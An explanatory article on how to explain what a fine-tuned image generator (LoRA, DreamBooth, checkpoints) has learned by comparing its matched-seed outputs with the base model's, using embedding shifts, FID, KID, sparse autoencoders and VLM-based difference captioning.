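# Explaining what a fine-tuned image generator has learned by comparing its outputs with the base model's

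## Fine-tuned image generators and the question of what they learned

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies train general-purpose generators, called base models, on very large collections of captioned images and release some of them for anyone to download. The best known of these are Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Base models handle a huge variety of prompts, but, as CTPwiki's *LoRA* explains, they can disappoint people who want something particular, such as one genre of manga, the look of black-and-white film noir, or hands in a specific position. So people fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a small set of pictures chosen for the purpose. Public websites now hold hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models, and most of their makers have never disclosed the pictures they used.

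An outsider can still learn something about a fine-tuned image generator by giving it and its base model the same prompts and studying how the images differ. Knowing how the models generate images helps in understanding what this comparison can show.

### From noise to picture

Most open image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it. At step $s$ of the noising process the result is

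$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_s$ shrinks from nearly 1 (a clean image) to nearly 0 (pure noise). The network receives $x_s$ and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so as to reduce the squared gap between the predicted and the actual noise. That gap is the denoising error.

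Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat until a picture remains. Most systems work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end.

The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers, and layers called cross-attention feed these into the network, so that different words affect different regions of the picture. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, describe a further device, guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{t}$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

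$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \eta\,(\epsilon_{t} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

A higher guidance scale $\eta$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt and leaves less variety.

The variety comes from the starting noise, which a random number generator produces from a number called the seed. With the same prompt, seed and settings, a model produces the same picture, at least on the same hardware and software. Changing only the seed produces a different picture of the same thing. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, a generator with 12 billion weights, includes sample code that specifies all of these inputs: a prompt about a cat holding a sign, a size of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a guidance scale of 3.5, 50 steps and a seed of 0. FLUX uses flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and also turns noise into an image gradually. The difference hardly matters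 when comparing outputs.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually continues the base model's training with the same objective on new pictures. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete model, which the community calls a checkpoint. DreamShaper and Realistic Vision are checkpoints derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *LoRAShield* (2025) reports that checkpoint files are often larger than 5 GB.

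A fine-tuned checkpoint can itself serve as a base model, so anyone comparing outputs has to pick the right base. *Adapters as Data* (2026), for example, works with 64,974 small add-ons, each of which teaches one synthetic face to the checkpoint Realistic Vision. The most common base family in the survey by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, is Illustrious, which is derived from the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Someone who compares an Illustrious add-on with plain SDXL will wrongly attribute to the add-on everything that Illustrious's makers changed. Merged models are even harder to compare because they blend several parents and have no single base, but they are fairly rare, accounting for 211 of the 23,163 models in that survey whose method of development was identifiable.

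DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image generator one subject from a few pictures. The training captions pair the subject with a rare string of letters, such as "sks", which means almost nothing to the base model. If the subject is a particular dog, "sks" becomes a trigger word, and a prompt containing "sks dog" produces that dog. Makers can also add regularization, which means mixing ordinary pictures of dogs into the training so that the model still draws ordinary dogs when the trigger word is absent. This makes comparing outputs harder, because those of a model trained this way may look just like the base model's until someone types the trigger word. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, looked for this combination in 13,224 files with detailed training records. About 12% used a rare trigger word, but only 22 files combined one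 with regularization. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sample may miss makers who want to hide what they trained, since they have little reason to leave detailed records.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns which numbers training may change. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the base model and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is small. Take a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. Full fine-tuning can alter a million numbers. LoRA with rank 16, the most common choice in the survey by Africa and colleagues, learns 32,000. The maker then shares only $B$ and $A$, in a file called a LoRA adapter. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at rank 32, Yuan and colleagues put the file at about 25 MB, against 5 GB for the full model. Users can also multiply the correction by a strength factor. At zero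 the base model comes back exactly, and at higher values the learned style or subject grows more pronounced.

DreamBooth and LoRA are easy to combine, and people often use them together. *FREE-Switch* (2026), for instance, trained LoRA adapters for SDXL with DreamBooth, at rank 64 for 1,000 steps with one image per step. As Yuan and colleagues point out, an adapter is useless without its base model, so anyone who has an adapter normally also has the base model to compare it with.

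### Turning pictures into something comparable

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel reveals very little, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes most pixels even though the picture shows the same thing. Researchers therefore use an encoder, a network that converts each picture into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content or style get similar embeddings.

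The most widely used encoder for this work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on a vast number of captioned pictures so that an image and its caption have nearby embeddings. Because image and text embeddings share one space, a researcher can test whether fine-tuning has moved the pictures' embeddings in the same direction that adding the word "vibrant" moves a caption's. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a researcher can show it a picture from each model and ask how they differ.

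### Two distributions

A prompt does not fix a picture, since every seed gives a new one. What a model assigns to a prompt $t$ is a probability distribution over images $x$, written $p(x \mid t)$. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Deciphering Personalization*, state the object of study on this basis. It is the divergence between

$$p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x \mid t) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{base}}(x \mid t),$$

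and to explain the fine-tuned model is to describe that divergence in terms a person can use.

A single pair of images is only one draw from each model's distribution, so it can mislead. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gave the one-word prompts "woman" and "man" to ten popular checkpoints, using the same seed and settings throughout, and compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Women were mostly nude, while men often wore professional clothes. Fixing the seed was the right way to make the images comparable, but one seed can't show how often a given checkpoint produces such images, or how much more often than its base.

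The other warning is that the difference depends on the prompt $t$. The two distributions may be nearly identical for "a bowl of fruit" and differ greatly for "a portrait of sks". Any overall measure of the difference, such as the mean embedding shift, which averages the change over many prompts, therefore depends on which probe prompts the investigator chose.

### How many models, and how well described

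*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories for models of every kind on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. For image generators, Wang and Gao reported that individuals had uploaded more than 80,000 personalized text-to-image models. In 2026, KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* reported that a search returned over 90,000 text-to-image models, including base models.

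Civitai, a site devoted to image generation, is bigger in this field. The first large study of it covered 87,000 models, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). By 19 January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic could collect 231,252 models, of which 9,948 were checkpoints and 221,304 were adapters of various kinds. The number of distinct files is higher, because a "model" on Civitai is an entry that can hold several versions, according to *Models*, the site's developer documentation.

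Many fine-tuned image generators come with little information about their training. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute scraped 63,288 image LoRA adapters from one large hosting platform and found that the training software largely determined how much information each file contained. About 21% of the adapters had a detailed header, written by one popular program, with information about the image set and how often each caption word occurred. Another program, used for 45% of the adapters, records the base model, a step count and a single trigger word.

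Wang and colleagues studied 23,947 image models on eight sites, all openly advertised for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, so the sample is unusual. About 92% of the models were listed with their base model and 77% with trigger words. Only Hugging Face has a field for training data, and it was filled in for 26 of the 621 models found there, about 4%. If other models are documented similarly, researchers can nearly always identify the base model for a comparison but can almost never identify the training images.

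Trigger words are a poor substitute for a description. The most common one in that sample, "1girl", was listed by 3,020 models and does not show how they differ. Some descriptions are misleading. Four developers pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, unrelated to what the models draw, into the pages of 12 models to trap people who re-upload other people's work. Yuan and colleagues add that uploaders may omit or disguise trigger words, and that sites such as Civitai rely mainly on uploaders' own tags to flag mature content or real people.

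### What changed, how much, and what the maker meant

People bring different questions to a fine-tuned model, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

Someone choosing a fine-tuned model wants to know what changed, whether or not its maker intended it. If a watercolour adapter also makes every face younger, they want to know about both changes. Without such an explanation, they have to prompt each candidate by hand and look at the results, as Wang and Gao describe, which is hopeless with tens of thousands of candidates. The same difficulty arises for *Stylus* (2024), a system that automatically picks adapters to suit a user's prompt. It had no access to the training sets, so it used a VLM to write better descriptions of the adapters than their makers had supplied.

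Someone checking their own fine-tuning already knows what was in the training set, but not how much the outputs moved or whether they moved too far. *LoRAtorio* (2025) measured how far the predictions of seven adapters, two of them deliberately spoiled, diverged from the base model's. The five sound adapters scored between 0.008 and 0.022. An adapter trained to memorise a single image scored 0.050, and one registered under the trigger word of a different concept scored 0.082. In this small sample, the memorising adapter matched its prompts as well as the sound ones did (35 on a CLIP-based score, where they ranged from 25 to 36), so a check of prompt-matching alone would have missed it. The size of the divergence did not show which fault an adapter had, but the mismatched adapter could be identified by its low prompt-matching score of 16.6.

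A platform moderator has the harder task of working out what an adapter's maker meant to teach, because the rules concern things like real people's faces and copyrighted characters. Wagner and Cetinic found that about 15% of Civitai's adapters were designed to replicate particular individuals. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the moderator has only the adapter and the base model, without a reliable description, a trigger word, training pictures or a list of suspected concepts.

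Qiu and colleagues' central point is that a list of changes in a generator's outputs does not show which change its maker intended. Suppose someone trains an adapter on forty photographs of an actor, most of them taken at premieres. The outputs may now show the actor's face, more evening dress, more flash photography and more red carpet. All four are real changes, but the maker wanted only the face. Qiu and colleagues define the maker's target as the concept that training repeatedly reinforced, and assume that it leaves a stronger trace in the adapter than incidental content does. This assumption is reasonable in most cases, but less so when the incidental content is as constant as the subject. If all forty photographs had shown the red carpet, repetition alone could not separate the carpet from the face.

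### What the outputs leave open

Comparing outputs does not show which weights changed, because quite different changes to a network can produce much the same pictures. Finding the changed weights requires examining the weights themselves. Africa and colleagues compute the leading direction of the change in each weight matrix that a LoRA alters, and feed these directions to a simple classifier. On 957 adapters trained on seven kinds of subject, such as faces, birds and textures, the classifier scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their concern is child sexual abuse material, and the method is attractive because it generates no images. Producing such pictures to inspect them may itself be a crime. But the classifier can only sort adapters into categories it was trained on, whereas comparing pictures can reveal a change nobody had thought to look for.

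Comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's also does not identify the training images. If the pictures have turned grainy and monochrome, the maker may have used film stills, street photography from the 1950s, or colour snapshots run through a filter. The outputs narrow down what the training images had in common but reveal little about individual images. An adapter that has memorised one picture and keeps reproducing it comes closest to an exception, but even then an observer needs the original to tell whether the model is copying a photograph or repeating a composition of its own.

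## Generating matched images and measuring how far they differ

The comparison starts with a list of probe prompts. For each prompt, the base model and the fine-tuned model each generate one image, using the same seed and settings. Both images are converted into embeddings, and the base model's embedding is subtracted from the fine-tuned model's. The average of these differences over all the prompts is the mean embedding shift. Most of these steps, including the selection of prompts, involve choices that can change the result.

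### Choosing the probe prompts

Researchers often take prompts from an existing collection. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, drew 10,000 at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by users of image generators. *PromptSplit* (2026), which compares unrelated generators, uses 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs.

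Prompts typed by users often specify a style. In one from the DiffusionDB sample, the user asks for a painting of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku by the artist H. R. Giger, as 4k digital art. If a fine-tuned model has learned watercolour, a prompt like that conflicts with what it learned, and the measured shift will probably be smaller than for "a man on a moped", which leaves the style open. Typed prompts are therefore better for predicting what users will notice, and plain captions are better for finding out what the model does when nobody requests a style.

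The measured difference also depends on how close the prompts are to the training subject. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on ten subjects, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, with about five pictures of each. The outputs moved further from the base model's for near-synonyms of each subject than for the general prompts. Testing only near-synonyms would therefore exaggerate how much the model changed overall, but leaving them out might hide most of the subject's effect.

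If the trigger word is known, it is best to run the whole prompt list twice, once with the word and once without it, and to keep the two sets of results separate. In each run, both models must receive exactly the same text, including the trigger word when it is used.

### Matching everything except the weights

The two models need the same image size, guidance scale, number of steps and sampler (the rule for removing noise at each step), because these settings alter the pictures by themselves. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO photographs. Raising either the guidance scale or the number of steps increased the images' distance from the photographs, as measured by FID, the standard measure, which is explained below. When the number of steps went from 15 to 50, two thirds of the increase in FID came from a drift towards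 simpler pictures with a single subject. Someone who rendered the base model at 15 steps and the fine-tuned model at 50 could easily mistake this drift for an effect of fine-tuning.

Even with identical settings, a fine-tuned model's images might just look unfinished, as if the base model had stopped early. *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (2024) tests for this by comparing images from tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 2 with base-model images made from the same prompts and seeds in 10, 15 and 30 steps. The tuned models' images were closest in style to the 30-step ones, which suggests that the models had learned a new style. But the margins were small, and for one model all three similarity scores lay between 0.29 and 0.30.

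Matching the seed gives both models the same starting noise, which strongly influences the picture. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven small diffusion models with different designs and training procedures, all trained on the same set of tiny photographs. Even the least similar pair produced closely matching images from the same noise about 70% of the time. Those experiments used deterministic samplers, which add no randomness after the start. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so one would expect at least as much resemblance after light fine-tuning, but the paper does not test this.

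With the seed and settings matched, any difference between the two images comes from the weights. Matching also saves images. For a given prompt, let $f$ be some number in the fine-tuned model's embedding and $b$ the same number in the base model's. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f-b)=\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,b).$$

With separate seeds, the covariance term is zero. With matched seeds, the two images usually resemble each other, so the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. The long-run average difference is the same either way.

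A matched pair from one seed may not represent how the two models differ in general. A small change in the weights can alter an early step of image generation so that a dog faces left instead of right. The two images then differ a lot, even though the fine-tuned model may have no general tendency to produce dogs facing left. Vague prompts make this problem worse. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) uses the prompt "Single Color Ball" to illustrate how much the image can depend on the seed when the prompt is vague.

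The remedy is to use several seeds per prompt, as *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) does when searching for prompts that separate two models. But if the aim is only to estimate the overall average from a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, then using 1,000 prompts with one seed each will give a more precise estimate than using 100 prompts with ten seeds each. Extra seeds reduce only the noise within each prompt, while extra prompts also reduce the error from sampling too few prompts. Claims about any individual prompt still need many seeds.

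### The mean embedding shift

Wang and Gao use the mean embedding shift as the starting point of FineXL, their system for explaining fine-tuned models in words and scores. Write $G_{\text{base}}(t,z)$ for the image that the base model makes from prompt $t$ and noise $z$, $G_{\text{ft}}(t,z)$ for the fine-tuned model's image, and $E$ for the image encoder. The shift is

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[E(G_{\text{ft}}(t,z))-E(G_{\text{base}}(t,z))\big],$$

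and with $n$ probe prompts the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[E(G_{\text{ft}}(t_i,z))-E(G_{\text{base}}(t_i,z))\big].$$

The paper's formula for the estimate omits the division by $n$ that its algorithm includes. This affects the length of the shift but not its direction, so the division is needed only when comparing lengths between runs with different numbers of prompts.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one rising with brightness and the other with graininess. Three probe prompts give the differences (0.20, 0.10), (0.10, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.00). The mean embedding shift is (0.20, 0.10), so the pictures have become brighter and somewhat grainier. In a real embedding no single number has such a clear meaning, so FineXL then decomposes the shift into aspects.

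To find out how many prompts are enough, Wang and Gao computed the shift from a large number of prompts and compared it with estimates from smaller samples. They measured the error as cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. They tested two sets of models, one trained on a style-transfer dataset of ordinary pictures restyled by an algorithm and the other on WikiArt, a collection of paintings.

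| Number of probe prompts | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for style transfer | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Error for WikiArt | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Wang and Gao conclude that 25 to 50 prompts suffice for the style-transfer set, where the changes are mostly in texture, and 100 to 200 for WikiArt. Even a small cosine distance can mean a fairly large angle. An error of 0.09 is an angle of about 24 degrees, and 0.02 is about 11 degrees, so 50 prompts give a rather rough idea of the direction for WikiArt.

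The errors fall roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as they should. If the differences for individual prompts scatter around the true shift $V$, and $s^2$ is the variance of that scatter at right angles to $V$, the expected cosine distance is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{2n\,\lVert V\rVert^2}.$$

The formula divides by the square of the shift's length, so with the same scatter, a shift half as long needs four times as many prompts. Wang and Gao's models had learned conspicuous art styles, so a model that has learned something subtler could need far more than 200 prompts. The table also measures only sampling error. If the prompts are of an unsuitable kind, even 500 of them will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

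### What the average hides

Now suppose the three differences are (0.3, 0), (−0.3, 0) and (0, 0), perhaps because the fine-tuned model brightens night scenes, darkens beaches and does not change portraits. The mean embedding shift is zero, although the outputs changed for two of the three prompts.

A simple precaution is to record the length of each difference before averaging. In this example the average length is 0.2, which shows that the two models' images do differ. Another precaution is to group the prompts by subject and compute a shift for each group. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to named visual attributes, scoring each prompt separately before averaging over prompts.

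A fine-tuned model can also lose variety without changing the mean. Suppose that, for one prompt and four seeds, the brightness number is −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the base model's images and 0 in all four of the fine-tuned model's. The differences again average to zero, but the fine-tuned model gives every image the same brightness. Lee and Kim found a milder case of this when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 images with COCO photographs. In one direction, associated mainly with brightness, weather and whether a scene was indoors, the two averages coincided but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs.

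Fine-tuning on a handful of pictures often reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which can be checked directly. Laria and colleagues (2024) generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and measured how much the images for the same prompt differed, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's internal features. If the average LPIPS is lower for the fine-tuned model than for the base model, the fine-tuned model has become more repetitive.

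### Colour histograms, FID and KID

The simplest alternative to embeddings is to compare colours. A program sorts the pixels of each set of images into a colour histogram and computes the earth mover's distance between the two histograms, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if the bars were piles of earth. Wang and Gao reject this method because it captures colour but not style or complex structure. For example, pictures of a ginger cat and an orange cushion may have nearly the same histogram.

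Comparing colours is a useful extra check. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues argue that the usual measures respond more to texture and to changes within a category than to colour. Their Color Drift Index applies a type of earth mover's distance to pixel colours on a standard chromaticity diagram, which represents hue and saturation but not brightness. The index could therefore miss the change if a model only made every picture darker.

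The most common measure of the distance between two sets of images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Inception, an older image-classification network. For each set of images, a program computes the mean embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the embeddings spread around the mean. Then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

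The first term is the squared length of a mean embedding shift, computed with Inception instead of CLIP. The second term compares the spreads. In one dimension the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the lighting example above, the first term is zero and the second is 0.05, so FID does detect the lost variety.

FID does not show the direction of the change. An FID of 20 could mean more grain, more portraits or fewer colours. Lee and Kim recover some of this information by splitting the distance into contributions from different directions and naming those directions using CLIP. When they compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a single direction, dominated by simplicity of composition, accounted for 24% of the total distance.

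FID also pools all the images in each set, so it doesn't depend on which prompt produced which image. If a fine-tuned model drew dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog", but its pictures were otherwise the same as the base model's, the FID would be zero. The mean embedding shift would be zero too, though the individual differences would be large. *PromptSplit* also criticizes FID for not capturing differences that depend on the prompt.

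Two different distributions can also have the same mean and covariance, which makes the FID between them zero. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single bell-shaped cloud of points and a mixture of four separate clouds. FID could therefore, in principle, fail to detect that a fine-tuned model had replaced a smooth range of faces with four stock types.

The more practical problem is that the FID estimated from a limited number of images tends to be too high. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares the training and test images of one photograph collection, whose true distance should be about zero. With 10,000 images the FID was still about 8.1, though it was falling as more images were added. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case this bias scales as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$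 the number of images. FID is usually computed with 50,000 images, but in some of that paper's experiments the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000.

Because the bias shrinks roughly as $1/n$, a program can estimate and remove most of it. One method splits $N$ images into a third and two thirds, computes the FID of each part against the reference, then doubles the result for the larger part and subtracts the result for the smaller, which cancels the $1/n$ terms. With a more elaborate version, Chen and colleagues needed 10,000 images to reach about the accuracy that the earlier method had at 50,000. Their theory assumes that one of the two distributions is known exactly, but comparing a fine-tuned model with its base requires sampling both.

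Using the same number of images throughout does not solve the problem, because, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out, the bias can vary between models enough to reverse a ranking. It is therefore risky to conclude from a small gap in FID that one fine-tuned model moved further from the base than another.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, avoids this bias. It uses the same Inception embeddings but compares them in pairs. With $x$ and $x'$ from the base model's images and $y$ and $y'$ from the fine-tuned model's,

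$$\mathrm{KID}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(x,y)=\left(\tfrac{1}{d}x^{\top}y+1\right)^3.$$

The function $k$ scores how similar two embeddings are. If images are as similar across the two sets as within them, the terms cancel and the KID is zero. The KID estimate is right on average at any sample size. It reflects only differences in mean, spread and skewness. CMMD, a more recent variant, uses CLIP embeddings and a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated medical images, describes CMMD as a modern alternative to FID. But KID and CMMD also reduce the pooled images to a single number, so they would miss the swapped cats and dogs too.

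### Comparing feature by feature

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained one with 32,000 features on embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without captions. They used it to compare generated images with real ones and found, for instance, that some popular generators underproduced bird feeders and overproduced palm trees.

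Laria, Han and colleagues replaced the real images with the base model's. For each feature $k$, with $a_k(x)$ the strength of that feature in image $x$, they computed

$$\omega(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[a_k(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[a_k(x)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both sets on average. Bohacek and colleagues treat scores below 0.1 as suppressed and above 0.9 as exaggerated, which corresponds to a change in average strength of about 2.2 either way.

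This gives far more detail than FID or KID, but the features are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one to work out what it represents. The dictionary is also fixed in advance, so a newly learned face may have no feature of its own and appear only as small changes across other features. Changes can also still cancel out, since a feature that becomes stronger for some prompts and weaker for others can average 0.5.

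### Comparing the base model with itself

These numbers are hard to interpret without a control. The standard control is to generate two sets of images from the base model, using the same prompts but different seeds, and measure the distance between them. This distance shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

In 2024 Laria and colleagues ran this control for 19 prompts, mostly everyday subjects and scenes such as "car" and "beach", with 1,000 images per prompt from each model. They also tested their own drift correction, an addition to the training that penalises changes in the model's noise predictions when the new subject is absent from the prompt. The averages, over all prompts and ten fine-tuned models, were:

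| Compared with the base model | FID | KID | Color Drift Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, different seeds | 31.3 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DreamBooth | 46.0 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| DreamBooth with drift correction | 29.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

In the control, which compares two sets of base-model images made with unrelated seeds, the FID is 31.3, although the true distance is zero. About two thirds of the DreamBooth model's FID of 46.0 would therefore have appeared without fine-tuning. The drift-corrected models have a lower FID than the control, even though they can't be closer to the base model than it is to itself. This is probably because their seeds matched the base model's, which gave the two sets similar pictures and hence similar sampling errors. These models did change, since they are clearly above the control on KID and colour.

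The control also has to use the same prompts as the comparison, because the base model's FID from itself varies with the prompt. It was 19.7 for cars and 44.6 for pedestrians. The DreamBooth models' FID from the base model for cars was 28.3, which indicates a change when compared with the control for cars but would not if compared with the control for pedestrians.

Laria, Han and colleagues plotted the distribution of sparse-autoencoder scores across features for the same control. The scores clustered tightly around 0.5, whereas most of the fine-tuned models had many features with scores near 0 or 1. Among thousands of features, a few will score far from 0.5 by chance, so the control's spread is a better guide than any fixed threshold.

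The same approach works for the mean embedding shift. The control is the shift between two base-model sets with different seeds, computed several times with fresh seeds. Its length will never be exactly zero, because random errors add up across hundreds of dimensions. If the control lengths fall between 0.04 and 0.07, the shift of (0.20, 0.10) in the earlier example, with a length of about 0.22, is well above that range. If the control lengths were around 0.2, the same shift would be no evidence of a change.

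This test is conservative when the fine-tuned comparison uses matched seeds, because the control contains seed noise that matching largely removes from the fine-tuned comparison. A small but real shift can therefore fall within the control's range. It then helps to split the probe prompts into two random halves and compute the fine-tuned model's shift for each. Two shifts that point the same way are evidence of a consistent change, even if both are small.

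Running the base model twice with identical seeds is also a useful check. The difference between the two sets of images should be zero or nearly zero. If it isn't, some setting or piece of software is varying between runs and needs fixing before any comparison with the fine-tuned model can be trusted.

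## Putting the differences into words

A mean embedding shift can show that a fine-tuned model's pictures have changed, but it is a list of several hundred numbers that someone choosing a model can't readily interpret. Most methods for describing the change in words work in two stages. A proposer writes many candidate descriptions, usually based on a small sample of images from each model. A ranker then scores each candidate against all the images and sorts the candidates by how well they separate the two models.

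Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this task set difference captioning in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. The aim is to find a description that is true more often of the images in one set, A, than of those in another, B. Here A would be the fine-tuned model's outputs and B the base model's. Swapping the sets and running the method again can show what the fine-tuned model draws less often.

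The two stages make up for each other's weaknesses. In 2023 no model could reason reliably over thousands of images at once, so the proposer had to work from a sample, and a small sample can suggest differences that are due to chance. The ranker can't write descriptions, but checking one is easy enough that it can go through every image.

### Candidates written in advance

*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) generates candidate descriptions without using the images. It fills in templates such as "a photo of a [slot] with [slot]" with the datasets' labels. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adds more candidates by completing openings such as "a photo of a cat that". One experiment used 3,700 of GPT-2's sentences for each kind of object.

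To rank a candidate such as "a photo of a cat with grass", GSCLIP goes through four steps:

1. It pairs the sentence with its negation, "a photo of a cat without grass".
2. CLIP converts both sentences and all the images into embeddings.
3. GSCLIP subtracts one sentence's embedding from the other's to get a direction $d$, which should stand for grass because the photo and the cat cancel out. For each image embedding $e$ it computes $|e\cdot d|$.
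4. A t-test compares these values between the two sets, and GSCLIP sorts the candidates by p-value, with the smallest first.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a candidate's high rank does not show which set has more grass. In their evaluation, Zhu and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if it contained the label of either set. Losing the sign is a drawback when explaining a fine-tuned model, because adding grass and removing it are opposite changes. The significance threshold of 0.05 is also lenient for so many candidates. If the two sets did not differ, about 185 of 3,700 sentences would pass it by chance.

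The bigger problem is the vocabulary. A fine-tuned model comes with no labels to put into the templates, and GPT-2 completes a sentence about cats with what people usually write about cats, so an unusual drawing style may never appear among the candidates.

### Candidates drawn from the images

VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues' method, takes its candidates from the images themselves. It draws 20 random images from each set and captions each one with BLIP-2. GPT-4 then receives the 40 captions, labeled Group A or Group B, and lists ten concepts that are "more likely to be true for Group A compared to Group B". VisDiff does this three times with fresh samples, for up to 30 candidates.

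The ranker is OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14, a large open version of CLIP. It computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each candidate description and each image. If a description fits set A better, A's images should tend to have higher similarities to it. VisDiff measures this with a separation score, AUROC, which is the probability that a random image from A has a higher similarity than a random image from B. A score of 0.5 means the description does not separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

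Suppose that, for "vibrant colors", three images from A have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22, and three from B have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. Pairing each image from A with each image from B gives nine pairs. A's image has the higher similarity in eight of them, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. VisDiff also runs a t-test and drops any candidate whose similarities do not differ significantly between the sets.

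Dunlap and colleagues also tried asking a VLM whether each image contained the candidate. This was less accurate, probably because yes-or-no answers don't capture degree. If fine-tuning makes every picture slightly grainier, the VLM may answer "no" for all of them. This method is also much slower, because for 30 candidates and 2,000 images a VLM has to answer 60,000 questions, whereas CLIP has to compute only 2,030 embeddings.

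### Captions, images or embeddings

Captions let a language model reason over many images at once, but the model can only find differences that the captioner mentioned. VisDiff failed to tell cupcakes topped with buttercream from those topped with fondant because the captions were too generic. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures. For example, one of its proposals was about the repetition of the word "bonsai".

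An alternative is to show the images themselves to a VLM. In 2023 this meant shrinking all 40 into one grid of four rows and ten columns, which lost detail. GPT-4V with this grid did slightly better than GPT-4 with captions when the differences were obvious, and slightly worse when they were subtle.

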